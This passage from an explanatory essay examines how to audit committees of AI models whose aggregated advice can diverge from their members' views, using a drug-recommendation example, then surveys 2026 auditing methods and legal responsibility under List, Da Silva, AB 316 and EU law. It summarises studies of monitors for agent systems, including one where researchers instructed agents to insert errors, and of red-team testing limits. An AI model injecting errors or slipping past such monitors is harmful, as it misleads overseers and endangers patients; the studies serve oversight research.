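The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use 3/n in the same way, including for subgroups such as age groups. The drug committee's auditor should also apply it to subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 patients are over 80 and the auditor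 finds no divergence among them, a rate of about 6% is still possible for that group.

To rule out a divergence rate above 1%, the auditor needs 299 cases without divergence, or 473 cases if the committee diverges on one. The auditor should choose the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the bound looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high. The cases must also be independent. If 300 cases consist of ten similar questions about each of 30 patients, and the committee diverges on all ten or none for each patient, the sample contains only 30 independent cases. Even with no divergence, the bound is then 9.5%.

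Rare divergence is much harder to rule out. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no divergence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 tests, that result is 0.77 times as likely when the true rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so it is very weak evidence that a developer has halved the rate. Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply need far fewer trials. If a test would produce harm in 90% of trials with an unsafe system and 10% with an acceptable one, a single trial without harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm.

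The auditor can take a similar shortcut when the committee's rule is a program. Each member can accept both premises, only p, only q or neither, so three members have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. The auditor can run the rule on all 64 without calling any model. Under the premise-based rule, exactly six lead to a recommendation that most members oppose. This test shows with certainty whether the rule can overrule a majority, but the auditor needs a sample of real cases to find out how often it will. If a chair model decides, the auditor has to run each profile many times, because the chair may respond differently to the same judgments.

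### When the estimate no longer applies

A divergence rate describes one committee facing one mix of cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly estimates failure probabilities for a fixed model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Changing a prompt can change the members' judgments or the weight the chair gives them, as in the earlier example of a chair told to withhold any drug whose safety a member doubts.

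Replacing a member changes which judgments occur together. Three copies of one model could pass 300 tests without divergence, but an auditor could not use those results to predict what would happen if different models replaced two of the copies, because the copies never disagreed in the tests.

The case mix can matter as much. In the earlier calculations, the divergence rate was 13.0% for patients for whom the drug was effective and safe, 5.6% if it was effective but unsafe, and 2.4% if it was neither. If these groups make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the sample, the overall rate is 5.8%. In a hospital where they make up 70%, 20% and 10%, the same committee would diverge in 10.4% of cases. If only the mix has changed and the auditor has a rate for each group, they can recalculate the average for the new mix. They cannot do this for a kind of patient missing from the sample. Similarly, *Refuse,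 Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms among 20 tested components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, but it does not extend this bound to new kinds of component or changed conditions.

### Audit methods for systems of agents

Several methods published in 2026 audit groups of agents while they work. Most look for task failures and do not check whether the group's answer matches its members' views.

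*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes iCORE-Audit, a program that records what the agents did, what work remains and who is responsible for it, and what evidence links the two. It checks that every claim affecting later work has valid evidence, and that no available agent is clearly better suited to a piece of work than the agent responsible for it. If a check fails, the program requests a repair from an agent and tests that too. The agents cannot improve their score by deleting difficult work, because the program locks the set of tasks before requesting a repair.

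In controlled simulations with three agents, this method had a final task score of 0.789, compared with 0.638 for a version that observed the same information but did not intervene. With a real language model, the scores were 0.667 and 0.356. The language model result comes from only 18 matched runs of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which chose from a fixed set of options. The method also assumes that the agents cooperate, and it guarantees correct results only if its checks can detect every relevant error. For the drug committee, it could report that no evidence supports the claim that the drug is safe, but it would accept a recommendation that M2 and M3 oppose unless someone had added a check for this.

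*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a method for choosing where to use a limited number of checks. It represents messages and results as a network in which each item points to those that depend on it. An item's weight is the number of rounds since its agent was last checked, multiplied by the number of items it could affect, including itself. For example, if an agent has gone unchecked for three rounds and four later items depend on its item, that item has a weight of 3 × 5 = 15. The program places checks where they remove the most unchecked weight from later work. At each check, a language model reviews everything since the previous one, and the system repeats any part the model considers unsafe.

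The researchers instructed 20% of the agents to insert errors. On a set of coordination tasks, this reduced the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.821. Two other methods reached 0.836 and 0.866, but BRA-Audit processed 17.2% and 28.4% less text than they did, respectively. Checking more items led to more false alarms. When no agent was inserting errors, BRA-Audit raised false alarms in 4.67% of reasoning tasks and 6% of research tasks if it checked 40% of the candidate items, and in 12% and 16% if it checked them all. These tests involved false or misleading content, but in the running example M2's vote for p and M3's vote for q are honest. An auditor of this kind could therefore approve every message and still miss that the committee had overruled both models.

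A third method tries to stop a failure before the run ends. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to read a run one step at a time, without seeing what comes next, and either let it continue or raise an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. The researchers collected about 2,300 runs from mathematics, programming and general tasks such as web research, and set aside 15% for testing. The training first contrasted each failed run just before its decisive error with the same run just after it, then rewarded the model for locating the error precisely.

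On runs it had not been trained on, AgentForesight found the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of sound ones. The best general-purpose model compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step in 54.0% but raised false alarms in 43.2%. On a combined score that penalises both missed errors and wrongly placed alarms, AgentForesight scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46.6. AgentForesight's combined score was much lower on general tasks (48.7) than on mathematics and programming (above 77). The researchers had inserted many of the errors, and these may be easier to recognise than natural ones. On the separate Who&When collection, AgentForesight found the right step in 57.7% of cases.

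As in the earlier work on finding the responsible agent, an error counts as decisive only if it made the task fail, so the method needs tasks with a clear measure of success. A committee can overrule most of its members and still succeed, and then there is no decisive error to find.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the final vote with an auditor that arranges the members' reasoning as a tree. Where the reasoning splits, the auditor compares the next few steps on each branch and follows the better-supported one. Across four systems and four sets of questions, the auditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another.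 The tests used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and every question had a known answer.

This method chooses the committee's stated position but does not check how that position relates to the members' views. Every answer it recovers from a minority also counts as a divergence from the majority. A high divergence rate can therefore mean that the committee is correcting its members' mistakes, so the auditor needs separate evidence about which side was right.

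*Habermolt* (2026) comes closer to testing the stated position itself. It compares ways to combine the opinions of agents that represent people into one statement. In one, a single model reads all the opinions and writes the statement. In others, the agents rank possible statements, and the researchers apply two formulas to the same rankings to isolate the formula's effect. They score each method by how often its statement is judged more representative than the single model's. This tests whether the statement fits the agents' opinions, but not whether the group answers connected questions consistently. An auditor of the drug committee would still need the comparisons in the fifth step.

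### Whether testing outputs is enough

A hospital might object that it needs good advice and has no reason to care what M2 thought. This is largely right if doctors have found the committee's recommendations sound for a large random sample of patients, and if the committee and the mix of patients stay the same. The members' views then add little to the decision to use the committee. Tests of its recommendations measure what affects patients, and they capture the effects of discussion and of the chair, which audits of individual members miss.

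Suppose the committee recommends an unsafe drug that most of its models would have refused when asked alone. Under the premise-based rule, the cause may be the way the rule combines their votes, and switching to a direct vote would prevent the mistake. Under a direct vote, M1 may have persuaded M3, and hiding M1's argument until M3 has voted would prevent that. Neither repair would prevent the other mistake, so a developer without the members' records would have to guess which to try.

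An auditor also can't reliably predict from a committee's outputs what will happen when a member is replaced. Consider two premise-based committees that both recommend the drug. In the first, all three models accept both premises, and the second is the running example. Suppose the developer replaces M2 in each with a model that rejects both premises. The first committee still recommends the drug, because M1 and M3 still form a majority for both premises. The second withholds it, because only M1 now accepts p.

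If the developer has records of how M1 and M3 judged 300 patients, it could ask the new model 600 questions, two for each patient, and calculate every new verdict from the rule. This works only if the members vote without reading one another's answers. If they discuss the case, the new model may change what M1 and M3 say, and the developer has to run the committee again.

The members' records can also reveal fragile verdicts. If the committee gives good advice for all 300 patients but 200 verdicts depend on a single vote, a small change to one model could alter many of them. In routine use, the auditor does not need full records for every patient. It may be enough to collect them for a random sample, for mistakes and before each model replacement.

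### When the vendor hides the members or the rule

An outside auditor may have much less information, for example if the vendor encrypts the members' outputs, as xAI does by default. What the auditor can conclude depends on which parts the vendor hides.

Suppose the vendor discloses that three models use the premise-based rule, but hides their judgments. If the committee accepts both premises and recommends the drug, 16 of the 64 possible profiles could have produced this answer. In six of them, most members oppose the recommendation. The auditor can't tell from the output which profile occurred or how likely each one was. But if the committee withholds the drug, the auditor knows that most members would have withheld it too, because the rule always recommends the drug when most members would. The committee therefore can't diverge from its members' judgments in session more often than it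 recommends the drug. If it recommends the drug in 61.5% of cases, as in the earlier example, this bound is valid but not very useful.

If the vendor provides the members' judgments but hides the rule, the auditor can measure the divergence rate directly. Some cases also help to identify the rule. If the committee recommends the drug on the profile of the running example, it is using neither a direct vote nor the veto rule. If it withholds the drug when M1 and M2 accept both premises and M3 rejects both, it is using neither the premise-based rule nor a direct vote. However, the auditor has to find patients who produce these profiles, and the committee may follow a different rule on profiles that have not yet occurred. A chair model may not follow any fixed rule.

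If both are hidden, the auditor can't estimate the divergence rate, because that requires comparing the committee's verdict with judgments the auditor doesn't have. The auditor can still measure how often the advice is correct and check whether answers to connected questions are consistent. Answering yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q" would be a contradiction, which separate votes on each question could cause. The auditor learns little from consistent answers, since they could come from the premise-based rule, a chair, or one model with no committee behind it.

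The auditor also cannot confirm that the vendor has left the system unchanged, but can detect some updates by repeating a fixed set of questions. If the committee's answers are normally stable and an update changes 1% of them, the auditor needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer.

The vendor may offer its own test results instead. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero rates and found that their counts measured different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted separate tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An auditor cannot simply use these numbers as n in the formula for independent cases.

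A reported divergence rate of "0%" is hard to interpret without a sample size. One divergence in 300 cases is 0.33%, which rounds to 0%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is then about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% if there were no divergences. The auditor should ask how many cases the vendor tested, how it selected them, what it counted as divergence and which version of the committee it used. The vendor may not have these records unless a law or contract requires it to keep them.

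A vendor that wants to keep its models secret could give the auditor each member's yes-or-no answers under neutral labels, together with the rule. The auditor could then calculate the divergence rate and check whether the verdicts follow from the rule, but would have to trust the vendor's claim that the answers came from the committee that advises the hospital.

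## Who answers for a committee's position

Suppose the committee recommends the drug, the doctor prescribes it, and it damages the patient's kidneys. Three vendors supplied M1, M2 and M3. A fourth company, the integrator, combined the models, chose the premise-based rule and sold the committee to the hospital. The patient may want to know who caused the injury, who is to blame, who must explain the recommendation and who has to pay, and each of these can be a different party.

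The injury had many causes, including the four pivotal votes on the premises, the integrator's choice of the premise-based rule over a direct vote, and the doctor's decision to follow the advice. Not everyone who contributed is to blame, because blame requires some fault. M2's vote on effectiveness was pivotal, but M2 also voted, correctly, that the drug was unsafe, so its vendor seems to have done nothing wrong. The integrator is to blame if it chose the rule carelessly, and the hospital is to blame if it used the committee without reasonable checks.

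The hospital is the first party that has to give reasons, because its doctor acted on the recommendation. It owes the patient an explanation even if nobody was at fault. Legal liability is the obligation to compensate for a harm. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability a party has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

### Whether the committee itself could be responsible

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a normatively significant choice, meaning that one option could be morally better than another. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and the control to choose between them. List restates these conditions in *Group Responsibility* (2019) and treats them as jointly sufficient for holding any entity responsible, whether a person, a company or a robot.

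The drug committee seems to meet the condition about choice, since its recommendation can help or harm the patient. This assumes that the committee is an agent and can make choices, which is doubtful if it only counts votes once.

The condition about judgment is harder to meet. The committee decides whether the drug is likely to work and whether it is safe, but none of its propositions is about right and wrong. Suppose M2 adds that it would be wrong to prescribe the drug before testing the patient's kidneys. The rule counts only M2's votes on the two premises, so M2's ability to make a moral argument does not give the committee that ability. List thinks companies can have this ability because they can set up procedures for making moral judgments and acting on them, for example through compliance departments and ethics committees.

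An integrator could imitate this by adding the proposition "it is acceptable to expose this patient to the risk" and requiring the committee to accept it before recommending a drug. The committee would also need the relevant facts. If the hospital had left the patient's kidney disease out of the file, the committee could not have judged the risk properly, even if its procedure worked well.

List holds that an agent has control only if it could have chosen differently and its own beliefs and goals made the difference, which they don't in a reflex or spasm. The committee could have declined to recommend the drug, and it recommended the drug because it accepted both premises. If a random number had broken a tie, the recommendation would have been closer to a reflex. The committee controls at most its own advice, because the doctor still decides whether to prescribe and the integrator can replace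 the rule.

The committee in the running example therefore fails the condition about judgment. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that an AI system could in principle meet all three conditions, but he does not claim that any yet does. Even if a committee met them, it would be hard to sanction. List suggests fines and operating restrictions for companies, but a committee of models has no money of its own, and switching it off would mainly harm the hospital and the integrator.

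### Responsibility gaps

If the committee is not responsible, the responsibility of the people and companies around it may seem too small for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List uses a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap occurs when three things are true:

- An entity that can act, but is not a proper bearer of responsibility, does something.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
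- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap.

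An injury to the patient does not always create a responsibility gap. A careful human adviser might have recommended the same drug on good evidence, and the patient might have had a rare reaction. The adviser would not have been responsible, so the third part of the definition would not be met. List gives the similar case of a stampede in which pedestrians, police and local government all behaved properly. A gap arises only if the recommendation would have been a fault in a human adviser, such as one that overlooks a clear warning in the patient's blood tests, and the vendors, integrator and hospital all took reasonable care. This combination will be rarer than injury alone.

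List shows that holding the members responsible instead of the group can fail even in a human court. In his example, each of three judges rejects a different one of three premises for liability, so the premise-based rule produces a verdict that no judge supports, as in the drug case with three premises. If judges are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, nobody is responsible for this verdict.

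If only pivotal votes count as contributions, nobody contributes to a decision that passes by a wide margin, even if everyone in the majority knowingly supported it. List mentions a subtler test, under which a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each judge's votes for two premises would pass this test, and one could then ask whether the judge knew how those votes would affect the outcome under the rule.

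For models, the same test identifies causes but not who is responsible. M1, M2 and M3 do not plausibly meet the three conditions either, so responsibility cannot pass to them and must rest with people and companies, or with nobody. List warns against concluding that a group must be responsible merely because nobody else would be. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the great damage it can cause, even when no human is responsible for that damage.

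### List's proposal and Da Silva's reply

List proposes to prevent these gaps before any harm occurs. Regulators would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility for what the systems do. The committee would need either to function as a moral agent or to have a representative, such as the integrator, that had accepted full responsibility in advance. Assets or insurance would cover compensation for an injured patient. Where moral agency is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability for the system's owners or operators, as in the food industry. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability on the grounds that "the algorithm did it".

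He describes two ways to build moral agency into a system. Developers could program moral constraints directly, which makes compliance easier to verify, but moral norms are hard to write down completely. They could also train the system on examples of good decisions, which may come closer to human judgment but is harder to verify. For the drug committee, an integrator could add the constraint "never recommend a drug that any member considers unsafe" and prove compliance by running the rule on all 64 possible profiles. The constraint would have protected this patient, but one member's mistaken objection could deny other patients a safe and effective drug.

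Da Silva rejects both halves of the proposal in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022). He thinks requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because moral AI may prove technically impossible. Doctors also injure and misdiagnose patients, so banning a more accurate medical system because it is not a moral agent could do more harm than good. Regulators can instead monitor such systems and withdraw those that prove dangerous. He also doubts that holding AI systems responsible would add much in practice. If an AI system cannot hold money, its corporate developer will probably hold the compensation fund, which is ordinary corporate responsibility.

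Da Silva objects that liability transfers are unfair. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is fully responsible, so a transfer makes someone fully liable who is not fully responsible. He also rejects the comparison with companies, because board members have more control over a company than anyone has over a system that keeps learning after its sale, and because company officers have agreed to their legal role. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without making anyone liable.

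How unfair a transfer would be depends on who receives it. Making M2's vendor pay for everything would be a clear case of what Da Silva objects to, because the vendor did not choose the rule and M2 detected the danger. The integrator, by contrast, chose the rule, could test it, earns money from the committee and can include the cost of insurance in its price. Da Silva accepts that people who have agreed to answer for a company can be answerable for its products. He adds that this principle comes from corporate responsibility and is not specific to AI, but that should matter little to a patient who receives compensation.

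His insurance scheme would pay the patient, but someone still has to fund it. If the developers do, they bear much of the cost he thought unfair, though it is spread more evenly. If taxpayers do, the integrator has less financial reason to choose a safer rule, unless the regulator provides another incentive. The scheme also wouldn't settle who owes the patient an explanation.

### Responsibility of those who designed and adopted the rule

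In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that no current AI system is a moral agent. They note that engineers call a system "autonomous" when it works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral laws. Blaming a failure on a system's autonomy confuses the two meanings and draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it. In their view, what looks like a system's decision always results from objectives and limits that people chose.

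An integrator cannot use the autonomy thesis as a defence against this view, because the thesis concerns only the committee's relation to its members, not to the people who wrote the rule. A recommendation that no model would give can still be exactly what the integrator's program should produce from the models' votes.

The case is harder when nobody foresaw the verdict. Suppose the integrator's staff never imagined that the committee with three premises could recommend a drug that all three models advise against. Each model can accept or reject the three premises in eight combinations, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible profiles. Six of them lead to a recommendation that every model opposes, and a program could list them in less than a second. The staff could easily have foreseen the verdict, so it is reasonable to hold the integrator responsible. The hospital shares the responsibility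 if it adopted the committee without asking how it turned votes into advice.

Now suppose the models discuss each case and a chair model writes the advice. The integrator tests the committee on 3,000 cases and finds no dangerous advice. Later, an unusual phrase in one patient's notes leads M1 to write an argument that misleads the other models and the chair, and the patient is injured. Nobody could have predicted this particular error. However, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of about one patient in 1,000, and the integrator accepted that risk when it sold the committee. The integrator is to blame if that was unreasonable, for example because a cheap safeguard was available. If the risk was reasonable and doctors working alone would have injured more patients, it is hard to blame anyone for this injury.

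Medsker and Virmani's claim that human choices lie behind every decision is therefore true here, but it does not settle who is at fault. List makes a related point by analogy with parents, who help to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The analogy has limited force for the drug committee, because an adult child can answer for an action and the committee can't. List does not think that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Both views thus hold people responsible for choosing and adopting the rule, but they differ on whether an AI system could ever bear any responsibility that remains.

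Sometimes nobody has chosen a rule, as when a root agent combines specialists' reports on safety and effectiveness. The integrator still divided the work and left the method of combination open, so never having picked a rule does not excuse it.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell presented the bill as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

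The statute's effect is narrower than that aim. It does not make anyone liable, so the patient still has to establish a claim on other grounds, such as negligence. Defendants may also present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault.

In the running example, the statute applies to all the companies and the hospital. The vendors developed the models, the integrator developed the committee and the hospital used it. None of them could avoid liability by arguing that the committee reached its position on its own. That defence would fail even if no member gave the verdict, as can happen with three premises, but the lack of a member who gave it could matter as evidence. M2's vendor could use M2's safety objection to argue that others were more at fault, and the integrator could argue that it did not foresee the verdict. A list of the profiles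 that produce such verdicts would weaken the integrator's argument considerably.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly to providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. It applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The integrator would be the provider of the committee and the hospital its deployer. The three vendors would normally be providers of general-purpose models, who have separate duties.

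As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. This duty applies to the system, whether or not any member gave the verdict. But the Act has no specific rule for committees and does not expressly require a log of each member's votes. An integrator might record only the final recommendation and argue that this is enough. A regulator could reply that such a log would leave out the safety objection that best explains the risk.

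The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If no model supported the recommendation, a faithful explanation would have to include the rule, because no model's reasons would lead to the result. However, the patient may not have this right. It covers only uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and advice about a drug is not clearly one of them. Treatment software may instead count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but that classification does not bring the right to an explanation.

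In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The logging duty follows these dates. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act but depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so in practice it will probably begin to matter in December 2027.

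The Act does not give the patient a claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but then withdrew it, which Medsker and Virmani regard as part of a wider regulatory retreat. A patient injured in the EU therefore has to rely on national law and the rules for defective products.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly includes software, and its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance notes. Liability is strict, so the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

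A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test applies to the committee as a whole, so the patient does not need to find a model that recommended the drug. A single bad recommendation does not prove a defect, since even a good product can occasionally be wrong, but the patient could argue that people are entitled to expect a medical committee not to recommend drugs against the advice of all its models, or at least to tell the doctor when it does.

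The integrator is the manufacturer of the committee. Each model is a component, a term that covers intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work. A model's manufacturer is also liable if the model made the committee defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the committee's design or the integrator's instructions.

| Source of the defect | Who is liable to the patient |
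|---|---|
| The premise-based rule | The integrator, while the vendors can rely on the exemption for components |
| M1's and M3's poor judgment about safety | The integrator and the vendors of M1 and M3 |
| A new rule that the hospital installed without the integrator's consent | The hospital, if the change was substantial |

When no member gave the committee's verdict, this suggests that the fault lay in how the committee combined the votes, which helps the vendors and leaves the integrator to pay. In the running example, the evidence is mixed, because M1 and M3 misjudged the drug's safety, and the rule then overruled M2 and M3 on the recommendation.

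A hospital that only uses a purchased committee is not a manufacturer under the directive, though it may be liable for negligence under national law. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds a committee for its own use. The integrator cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor should have noticed the danger, because another party's contribution to the harm does not lower a manufacturer's liability. The integrator also cannot exclude its liability by contract.

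The integrator might claim that nobody could have known about the defect. The directive allows this defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough to discover the defect, although member states may restrict it. The defence would probably fail for the premise-based rule, because Kornhauser and Sager had described the underlying problem by 1986 and anyone can find the affected profiles by listing them. The defence is more likely to succeed when the danger arose from an unpredictable discussion between models.

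Under the directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the patient's claim is plausible, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

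A company that never recorded the votes, or deleted them, may be able to comply with a disclosure order without revealing anything useful. The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the party responsible, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could have lost the votes long before a patient with slowly failing kidneys went to court.

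### The Air Canada ruling

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, shows how the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a company that tried to separate itself from its software. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

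Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

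By the same reasoning, the hospital would answer for advice that it passes on to a patient as its own. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot had produced its answer, and the result would have been the same if the information had come from an ordinary page. If a court followed this approach, it would not matter that no member of the committee gave the verdict. The patient would still have to prove negligence, and a hospital that had tested the committee thoroughly might win. A small-claims ruling about an airline ticket also carries limited weight in a medical case in another jurisdiction.

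The tribunal also accepted Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare, because Air Canada was in the best position to show what that fare would have been and had not done so. A hospital that held the committee's votes but did not produce them could face a similar inference.

### Whether the law should require a record of every step

Anita Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, argues that current liability rules assume a single AI system with a known developer, deployer and user. In newer systems, a coordinating agent may choose specialist agents from other companies while it works, so no person selects the combination. A hospital using such a system may not know which agents took part.

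She thinks this complicates several legal doctrines. Rules about component parts assume that a manufacturer decided in advance which parts to use. Rules that make a principal answer for an agent require that someone authorised the agent's actions. When several parties contribute to one harm, a court needs evidence of each contribution before it can divide the damages, and most multi-agent systems do not keep that evidence.

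Srinivasan therefore proposes that the law require a log whenever one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Legislators would then choose whether to make every developer liable for the full amount, divide liability by fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. Some technical standards for such records already exist, but she finds that no law requires companies to use them.

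Her argument applies only partly to the drug committee, because the integrator selected all three models in advance. It would apply more fully if a root agent found a safety specialist during the consultation and chose one the integrator had never tested. Even then, some of the existing rules are less limited than she suggests. AB 316 denies the autonomy defence to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, although she objects that it does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. It leaves open how to divide the damages. When several companies are liable, the EU directive already makes each answerable for the full amount, which is one of her own options. It is less clear whether an integrator that lets its agent pick any available tool has consented to each choice, as the directive's definition of a manufacturer's control requires.

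The patient may not need this tracing to receive compensation. If the hospital is liable for all the advice it passes on, or the integrator for the whole committee, the patient can claim the full amount from that party without knowing how M1, M2 and M3 voted. The party that has paid needs the tracing if it wants to recover some of the money. To claim against the vendors of M1 and M3, the integrator would have to show that these models accepted the drug as safe and that their judgments, rather than the integrator's own rule, made the committee defective. Integrators and hospitals therefore have a financial reason to keep records even if no law requires it.

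The incentive to keep records is weakest in the cases where they matter most. An integrator that suspects its own rule is the problem may prefer not to keep evidence of it. The EU directive lets an integrator waive its right to recover money from vendors that are small companies, and an integrator that has done so has less to gain from tracing the fault. The patient also needs evidence to prove a defect or negligence, and may need to claim against a vendor if the integrator goes bankrupt. A legal duty to keep records would help in all these situations.

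Logs of handoffs would not be enough for a committee. They could show that M2 reported a likely benefit and a safety risk, but not that the program counted the two reports separately and ignored M2's opposition to the drug. To divide the cost between the integrator and the vendors, a court would need the rule for combining the votes as well as the votes themselves. For a committee with a chair model, it might need reruns with some votes changed, which are possible only if somebody has kept the exact versions of the models and prompts that produced the advice.
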